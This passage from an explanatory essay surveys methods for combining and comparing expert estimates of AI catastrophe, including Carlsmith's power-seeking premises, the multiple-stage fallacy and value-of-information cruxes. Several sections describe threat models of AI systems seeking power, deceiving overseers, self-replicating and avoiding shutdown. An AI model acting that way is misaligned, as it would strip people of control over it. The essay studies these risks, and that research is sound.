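Nobody had asked the participants for their triplets. As of May 2026, Lohn had not seen anyone use Belief and Plausibility for AI risk. He recommends that policymakers who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. He concedes that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, which they have practised more. High Plausibility is also easy to reach, because any unstudied claim has it.

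### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and both are certain of no catastrophe for the rest. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Lohn combines them as follows:

1. Multiply the parts that agree. Both experts support catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and both support no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
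2. Add up the conflict, where one expert supports catastrophe and the other supports none: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29.
3. Decide what to do with the conflict. Yager's rule adds it to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes it and divides the other parts by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

If the experts admit some ignorance, an outcome also gains support when one expert favours it and the other doesn't know. The table shows how much the result depends on what each expert meant by the part of their answer that they didn't assign to catastrophe.

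| What the rest of the answer means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | [0.15, 0.85, 0] | [0.2, 0.8, 0] | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
| The same, but the analyst trusts each expert only 30% | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] | [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] |
| Ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] | [0.2, 0, 0.8] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |

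The combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, and most of that difference comes from the meaning of the experts' answers, not from the choice of rule.

Dempster's rule can give strange results when experts strongly disagree. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The rule removes every combination of diagnoses in which the doctors disagree, so it gives the tumour 100%, although both doctors considered it very unlikely.

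Something similar can happen with AI. If one expert's triplet is [0.99, 0.01, 0] and another's is [0.01, 0.99, 0], Dempster's rule gives [0.5, 0.5, 0]. The experts contradict each other almost completely, but the combined triplet contains no ignorance. Yager's rule gives about [0.01, 0.01, 0.98] because it counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance.

Defenders of Dempster's rule can fairly blame the inputs for the 100% combined Belief in a tumour. If each doctor assigned 10% to ignorance and reduced the other parts in proportion, that Belief would fall to about 1%. Experts on AI catastrophe should rarely assign 0% to ignorance.

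A more serious problem is that both rules assume independent evidence, but AI experts read many of the same papers. Suppose ten experts have read one article, and each is 15% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest. Either rule would give a Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, from that single article. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. This method works more like an average and gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] for the middle row of the table.

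### Unsure experts and divided panels

Panels have to record ignorance too, and LEAP's organisers found a way to separate it from disagreement. When a question asked for a quantity, each panelist gave a median and the values below which they saw a 25% and a 75% chance of the outcome falling. The organisers fitted a distribution to each person's answers, combined these distributions, and divided the total variance into two parts:

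total variance = average of individual variances + variance of individual means

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* used this method to attribute 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts to their own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%. The median of their lower quartiles was 9% and the median of their upper quartiles was 28%, so a typical expert's range was about as wide as the spread between experts. Among the public, individual uncertainty made up only 37% of the variation.

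A panel should report how unsure each expert is separately from how much the experts disagree, because the two call for different responses. Suppose two panels each forecast 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On the first, every expert forecasts 20%, give or take 10 points. On the second, half the experts are certain that the answer is 10% and half are certain that it is 30%. The first panel needs more data, while members of the second should compare their reasons, since at least half of them must be wrong.

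LEAP's split covers questions about quantities, so it doesn't apply to the probability of catastrophe. Variance is also a poor measure of disagreement about rare events. If half a panel said 20% and the other half said 0.12%, their disagreement would account for only 11% of the variance in the outcome, even though the estimates differ by a factor of 167. A panel estimating the probability of catastrophe should publish the full spread of its members' estimates and also ask each member for a range or a triplet.

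Experts' ranges need checking too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's consensus. Some did, while others may have been consistently over- or underconfident. The test assumes that the consensus is close to the truth, so an expert who confidently and correctly disagreed with the group would do badly on it.

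Experts can also disagree about different parts of a forecast. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about those effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress.

### When one number is enough

In a discussion on Marcus's newsletter, a researcher who models AI risk argued that P(doom) matters only for specific decisions, so analysts should first work out the thresholds at which those decisions would change. The threshold for the $1 trillion rule is 1%. Someone whose range is 5% to 40% can report 20%, because every probability in the range supports the rule. If the range is 0.1% to 20%, a single number would hide that the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

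One number is also enough when the decision can't wait and the policy would work equally well under every model. It misleads when research could change the decision, or when the policy would work only under some of the models. For example, Farah's 4.1% makes the $1 trillion rule look worth $4.1 trillion. But if the rule works only when developers can correct their systems, it reduces the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, and its expected benefit is about $95 billion.

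## Breaking the estimate into steps

A probability of catastrophe combines many judgements, such as whether anyone will build dangerous AI, whether its makers can control it and whether people would stop it in time. Two people can find out which of these divide them by splitting the total into steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened. For three steps the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

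### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the estimate into steps for one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems with faulty objectives take power from people. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy and persuasion), make plans to reach objectives, and understand what they could do with more power. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He worries that they would have a reason to seek power because it helps with almost any objective.

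He gave each premise a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones were true. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
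5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

The 65% at step 4 is conditional on the first three premises being true, so the chance that all four are true is only 13.5%. Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe more broadly than the 2023 debate project did. His definition covers any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, so step 6 could be true even if nobody died.

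He described the numbers as unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Optimistic values for every premise gave a total of about 1%, and pessimistic values gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but only step 3 or step 5 could have doubled it alone, because even certainty at any other step would have left the total below 8%.

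### The same premises, other people's numbers

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the report, and 12 reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a panel of superforecasters about the same premises. They answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their forecasts until May 2023. Carlsmith published their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares these medians with his original figures and those of three reviewers: the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the philosopher David Thorstad.

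| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 25% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 90% | 65% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 50% | 98% |
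| Product of the steps | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Total the person or panel gave | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters' stated total is about five times the product of their median estimates for each step. This can happen even if everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first gives 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. A group's step medians may also not match the estimates of any one member.

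Other skilled forecasters who knew Carlsmith's argument gave much higher numbers than the superforecasters' 1%. Samotsvety (2022), whose 11 participating members had mostly read or skimmed the report, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Among the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining, the combined figure was 14%. The later deadline and the absence of step 6 explain some of the difference, but even the lowest answer was three times the superforecasters' figure.

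### Locating a disagreement

Because the totals are products, the ratio between two people's totals is the product of their ratios at each step. Logarithms turn this into a sum:

log(total A ÷ total B) = log(a₁ ÷ b₁) + log(a₂ ÷ b₂) + … + log(a₆ ÷ b₆)

Here a₁ is A's probability for the first step, b₁ is B's, and so on. Dividing each logarithm on the right by the one on the left gives that step's share of the disagreement. The table shows the results for two pairs, using base-10 logarithms.

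| Step | Carlsmith ÷ superforecasters | Log | Share | Kokotajlo ÷ Aschenbrenner | Log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.09 | −6% | 3.08 | 0.49 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.89 | −0.05 | −4% | 1.13 | 0.05 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.69 | −0.16 | −12% | 1.88 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 4 | 2.60 | 0.41 | 30% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 5 | 8.00 | 0.90 | 65% | 4.75 | 0.68 | 35% |
| 6 | 2.38 | 0.38 | 27% | 1.96 | 0.29 | 15% |
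| Product of the steps | 25 | 1.39 | 100% | 84 | 1.92 | 100% |

The negative shares mean that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They thought APS systems were more likely to arrive and harder to align, but they doubted that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Persuading them that AI will advance quickly would therefore not narrow the gap. If both sides became certain of step 1, Carlsmith's total would rise to 7.9% and the superforecasters' product to 0.26%, raising the ratio between them from 25 to 30.

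Step 6 accounts for 27% of this gap, and Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics. Someone could agree with him about everything AI will do and still think a future run by AI might be good. Without step 6, the two sides' estimates differ by a factor of 10.

Kokotajlo gave a higher probability than Aschenbrenner at every step. Kokotajlo expected APS systems by about 2030 and doubted that people would get usable warnings. Aschenbrenner expected the systems later, thought that people could correct failures fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems worked together to deceive them, and suspected that uncorrected systems would have values only subtly different from ours. They differ most on step 5, but even if they agreed on it completely, their totals would still differ by a factor of 18.

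The shares become useless when two totals are close, because the logarithm of their ratio is near zero. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave totals of about 2%. Wallace put step 1 at 10% and step 4 at 95%, while the engineer put them at 90% and 10%. They differ by a factor of nine or more at each of these steps, but in opposite directions, so comparing only their totals would have missed the disagreement. For such a pair, it is better to list the ratio at each step.

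Once two people know which step divides them, they can look for questions about it that will resolve soon.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which implies an overall chance of no more than about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, according to *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance of nomination at 75%.

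Yudkowsky used this case to name the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He identified three errors behind it. People don't update enough on the success of earlier stages when they estimate later ones, they leave out other ways to reach the outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 100%.

Treating the steps as independent can cause a large error. Suppose a catastrophe requires testing, regulation and emergency shutdown all to fail. Institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing if they are competent and a 90% chance if they are incompetent. Each safeguard therefore has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But if testing fails, institutions are probably incompetent, so the chance that regulation fails rises to 82%. If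 both fail, the chance that shutdown fails rises to 89%. The correct product is 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36%.

Reluctance to give high probabilities also lowers the total. If the right total for a six-step chain is 50%, the steps must average about 89%. Someone who never gives any step more than 80% can't get a total higher than about 26%.

Leaving out routes to catastrophe also lowers the total. Carlsmith acknowledged that multiplying his steps gave only a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added one or two percentage points for such cases. Kokotajlo, who raised the multiple-stage problem in his review, gave a total 21 percentage points above the product of his own steps.

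A more recent dispute involves both problems. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI. He gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people don't shut the systems down after near misses, and an 80% chance that the systems could defeat humanity. He argued that he had avoided the fallacy because each figure assumed failure at the earlier stages.

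Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that calling the figures conditional doesn't make them so. If ordinary training had failed, that would be a reason to think alignment is hard and better methods would fail too. Raising the third and fourth figures to 60% and 70% for that reason would bring the total to 9%. Harms also pointed out that the chain omits misuse, which the blogger separately put at 8%. The 2.6% is a legitimate estimate of the risk from misalignment, but it doesn't cover the larger part of the total risk from AI.

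People can also choose their steps to reach a total they already had in mind. Yudkowsky warned that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages to lower the total. One check is to split the argument into a different number of steps and see if the total changes. Carlsmith's shorter version has three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and their product is about 5%, as in his six-premise version. This is only weakly reassuring, because he had grown used to the six premises and deliberately made the versions agree. Good Judgment's survey used a better check, asking forecasters whether the product of their steps differed from the probability they would have given directly.

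### Replies, and the argument from survival

Yudkowsky advised against breaking the estimate into steps altogether, calling it "a doomed methodology". Carlsmith replied, in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many things it requires. His example of an event that does require many things was being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, soon after winning the lottery.

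Yudkowsky had also cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people for later revival) would work as an especially bad case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages succeeding and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having really seen those stages succeed. But he wrote that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who continue at each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the final share. Businesses can measure those shares, though, while nobody can measure how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster leads to a loss of human power.

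*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. Someone who lists many alternative routes to disaster and slightly overestimates each can end up with a total that is far too high. Twenty independent routes at 0.5% each give a 10% chance that at least one occurs. At 2% each, which feels hardly different, the chance is 33%.

Nate Soares, co-author of the book that Bentham's Bulldog reviewed, assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. He thought shortening the chain was not a sufficient remedy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he proposed that forecasters also write down what would have to go right for humanity to survive, give those conditions probabilities, and reconcile the two results.

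Suppose Iris gives each of six steps to catastrophe a 60% chance, which makes the chance of catastrophe 4.7%. She then lists three things she thinks survival requires: enough time, competent researchers and cautious companies. She gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, so survival has a 34% chance and catastrophe 66%. The two estimates of catastrophe can't both be right. She might decide that her 60% figures were too low given that the earlier steps had already happened, or that people could survive without one of the three conditions.

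Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but raised the second objection against Soares's list. For instance, people might survive even if AI arrived within 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. A survival chain can also inflate the risk, just as a catastrophe chain deflates it. In Harms's example, someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, because 99% sounds reasonable, ends up with a 63% chance that it kills everyone. Using both chains is useful because their biases run in opposite directions, so a forecaster who gets very different results from them knows that at least one set of numbers is wrong.

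### What people argue about in public

Few experts have published a chain like Carlsmith's. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead looks for points of disagreement in episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and its September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes. Language models extracted guests' conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. The models then compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions about existential risk, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory.

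For those pairs, the models identified "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Most of the remaining disagreement concerned definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that good AI systems will block bad ones, much as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy answered that there is no second chance after an existential failure, and compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In Carlsmith's chain, their dispute would fall mainly between steps 3 and 5.

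Speakers often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of transcripts could miss moral disagreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that the 2023 debate project, where participants had months to state their values, also found little moral conflict. The method does find moral conflict in arguments about AI companions, where a third of the disagreements were about values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

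The study is directly relevant to catastrophe, but it counts contradictions without measuring how much each one changes anyone's probability. One disagreement about values could matter more than ten about causes. Step 6, for example, is one of six premises but produced over a quarter of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. The podcast's guests are also a selected group, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them.

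### The pace of AI or its effects

In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to the US economy in each case. They could then separate disagreement about the pace of progress from disagreement about its economic effects, and they found that more of the disagreement was about the effects.

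The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance. Assuming rapid progress, they forecast annual growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. Their forecasts were fairly close together when they assumed no scenario, but the range of plausible outcomes widened when they assumed rapid progress.

This evidence bears on catastrophe only by analogy, because the survey covered growth, employment and wealth. Two economists who both expect 3.5% growth could hold very different views about extinction. The result does match the 2023 debate project, in which the two sides also gave similar forecasts of AI's economic abilities. But it need not hold for every pair of people, since a quarter of the gap between Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner came from step 1, which covers only whether the technology will exist by 2070.

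## Finding the questions that would change each side's mind

Splitting an estimate into steps may show two people that they disagree about whether an AI disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power. They then need a crux, which is a question that events will answer before any such disaster and whose answer would change what at least one of them thinks about the main risk.

The main question here, U, is whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. A candidate question, C, is a crux for someone if their probability of U would be different after a "yes" to C than after a "no". The answer to almost any question about AI would change that probability slightly, so a useful measure must also count how far each answer would move it and how likely each answer is.

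Some people use "crux" for any event that would greatly change their mind, however unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues call these events red flags if they would raise the risk estimate and green flags if they would lower it. In their 2023 debate project, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. But the median skeptic gave that only a 0.25% chance, so expected to learn very little from waiting to see whether it happened.

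### Why the two answers must average back

Take two forecasters, each with a crux that has a 20% chance of a "yes". The concerned forecaster, now at 25%, would fall to 6.2% after a "yes" and rise to 29.7% after a "no". The skeptic, now at 1%, would rise to 3.37% or fall to 0.41%. As with the slow and rapid scenarios of AI progress, the later estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average back to the present one:

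Concerned: (0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

Skeptic: (0.2 × 3.37%) + (0.8 × 0.41%) = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%

The concerned forecaster's beliefs can be represented as 1,000 equally probable futures, 250 of which contain a catastrophe. Sorting the futures by whether the event happens doesn't change that total. About 12 of the catastrophes fall in the 200 futures where the event happens, and about 238 in the 800 where it doesn't.

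Someone who expects their later estimates of the risk to be higher, on average, than their present one already has a reason to raise it. One skeptic in the project put the risk at 0.000001%, then guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. The skeptic concluded from this that the forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

The rule also limits how much a skeptic can expect to move. A person at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of reaching 1% or more, because 10% × 1% already equals 0.1%. Skeptics who expect only small changes may therefore just be following the rule.

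### Value of information

The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects to learn about U from the answer to C. Rosenberg and colleagues measure it with the logarithmic score from forecasting tournaments, using base-10 logarithms. If someone moves from an old estimate p to a new estimate q, and q is right, their expected score improves by an amount called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

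KL(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

VOI is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

The most informative question imaginable is U itself. Its VOI equals the entropy of the person's estimate, a measure of how uncertain they are:

maximum VOI = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

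Dividing a question's VOI by this maximum gives its "percent of maximum", the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer should remove.

| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| KL if the event happens | 0.0536 | 0.0076 |
| KL if it doesn't | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Percent of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The concerned forecaster expects to learn over five times as much as the skeptic. But the skeptic is nearly certain already and has only a tenth as much to learn, so the crux removes a larger share of the skeptic's uncertainty. These two examples roughly match the medians for each participant's own most informative question, which were 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics.

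### Value of discrimination

A question can teach both people a lot and leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures the expected change in the gap between them. It starts from a measure of disagreement, D, which adds what each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. For estimates a and b, the formula simplifies to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds:

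D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a) = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

VOD = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if C doesn't happen]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. The odds corresponding to w are the square root of the product of their odds. Dividing VOD by D then gives VOD as a percentage of its maximum.

If a question's VOD is positive, the two people should disagree less once they know the answer, and the question is a convergent crux. If the VOD is negative, they should disagree more, and the question is a divergent crux.

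In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030. If it didn't, Alice would drop to about 0.1% and Bob to 0.7%. Their disagreement is almost entirely about how likely the explosion is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Either outcome would bring their estimates of the risk close together, so the question's VOD is 99.3% of its maximum.

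### The best convergent crux

Nothing in the project came close to that. Its best convergent crux was whether, by the end of 2030, independent evaluators would conclude that leading AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The evaluators could be ARC Evals (now called METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or any project with similar aims.

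Pairing each of the 11 skeptics with each of the 11 concerned participants gives 121 pairs. This question was the best convergent crux due by 2030 for 49 of those pairs, while the runner-up was best for only seven. The pair with the median result, by percent of maximum, was a skeptic and a concerned participant given the aliases Blake and Yael, respectively.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | D |
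|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.4928 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.6961 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.4010 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes the compromise probability 22.17%. The expected D is therefore (0.2217 × 0.6961) + (0.7783 × 0.4010) = 0.4664, about 5.35% below its current value. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the gap in points and report an expected fall from 22.7 to 21.5. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7.

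A "yes" would widen the gap between the two by almost eight points. All of the expected narrowing comes from the more likely "no", after which Yael would worry less. The groups showed the same pattern. The median skeptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes" but gave that answer only a 1% chance, while the median concerned participant would have fallen from 25% to about 23% after a "no".

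Even this small convergence depends on using the compromise probability. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected D is 0.494, so she had no reason to expect the gap to close. With Blake's 15%, the expected D falls by almost 10%. Yael's later estimates must average 22.9% under her own probabilities, but Blake thinks the reassuring answer is more likely than she does, and so expects her estimate to fall to about 21% on average. When two people give a crux different probabilities, each can expect the other's estimate to move more.

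Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some in the concerned group said it would reassure them, since evaluators good enough to detect such abilities by 2030 might detect them in time. Others thought it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner, and some thought the two effects might cancel out.

### What else would change their minds

Organisers and participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and an hour on each of four. The table gives median results, as percentages of the maximum, for some of the strongest and weakest cruxes.

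| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptics | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% | 2.11% |
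| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |

Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would have lowered their risk estimate from 25% to 6% if the alignment researchers had halved theirs. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question would not have changed their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that any change would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds.

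Riley (an alias), a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would have dropped to 15% after a "yes" and risen to 33.8% after a "no". Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, would have kept the same estimate either way. The question is so divergent because both thought "no" more likely, and a "no" would have widened the gap between them. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants saw a change of mind among trusted peers more as a sign of surprising new information than as a social cue to follow. If so, the peers' reasons would be a better crux than their numbers, because the other side could examine those reasons too.

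The rest of the two lists hardly overlapped. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment. If most people who had studied the problem had accepted a solution in principle, the concerned group's median would have fallen from 25% to 2%, and the median skeptic's estimate would not have changed. Skeptics cared more about lethal technology and about AI systems actually seeking power, because they doubted that anything could kill everyone quickly and gave little weight to theoretical arguments.

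The question about near-term economic growth was uninformative for the median member of either group. Many saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some noted that the US economy had grown by 4% a year in the late 1990s without advanced AI. Whether growth would be explosive by 2070 was the concerned group's most informative question, but participants disagreed about what it would imply. Ten of the 22 thought explosive growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth to mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others that very powerful AI existed.

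Each question the project tried thus left most of the disagreement in place. What happens by 2030 may reveal too little about what happens by 2100, or better questions may exist. Participants never gave forecasts conditional on several answers at once, so adding the percentages together would not show their combined effect. The rankings are rough because each side had only 11 people. When the researchers redrew their sample at random many times, the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely noise.

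### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried getting cruxes from experts individually. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. The main question this time was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

An interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely by a near date, often 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. The person chose the best event and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They repeated the exercise for a later date, such as 2050, assuming the first event had happened, and usually once more for 2070. This produced a conditional tree, a chain of events with an updated risk at each branch.

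The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk below 1%, spent about a minute on each. The best questions, and a few others chosen for variety, went into a longer survey at about 20 minutes per question. The panel also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was 11, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

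The comparison set a low bar, because people on those platforms pick questions that interest them and nobody had selected the popular ones for what they reveal about extinction. One person can also shift an average over eight people a lot. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, but one person's answers scored 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

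The same question came first among 2030 questions in a separate survey of 11 concerned experts, so it may be a crux for both sides. On other questions, the groups differed much as they had in the debate project. For example, whether the world would still lack an aligned human-level AI by 2070 scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters. One popular platform question, about machines matching human intelligence, was among the experts' three best, so the ninefold advantage may hold only for skeptics.

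The method takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions. They also had trouble predicting which questions experts would value. Colleagues standing in for the experts helped filter the list, but a question picked at random from those that had scored badly ranked second with the real experts for 2030.

### Asking language models for cruxes

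Language models could make these questions much easier to find if they could identify what their own conclusions depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, using forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus. They asked models to name in advance the factual questions on which repeated forecasts of the same event would differ. They then generated those forecasts, compared them in pairs and extracted the questions on which each pair actually differed.

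One crux named in advance for a game between Iowa State and Kentucky was whether free throws would decide it. But the forecasts actually differed on details such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

To score the match, the researchers pooled the two lists, grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and calculated the share of groups with entries from both lists. For basketball the share was 13.4%, against 39.2% when the labels were shuffled at random, so the two lists were mostly about different things. For the Metaculus events the shares were 39.9% and 70.9%. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast did better but still missed many.

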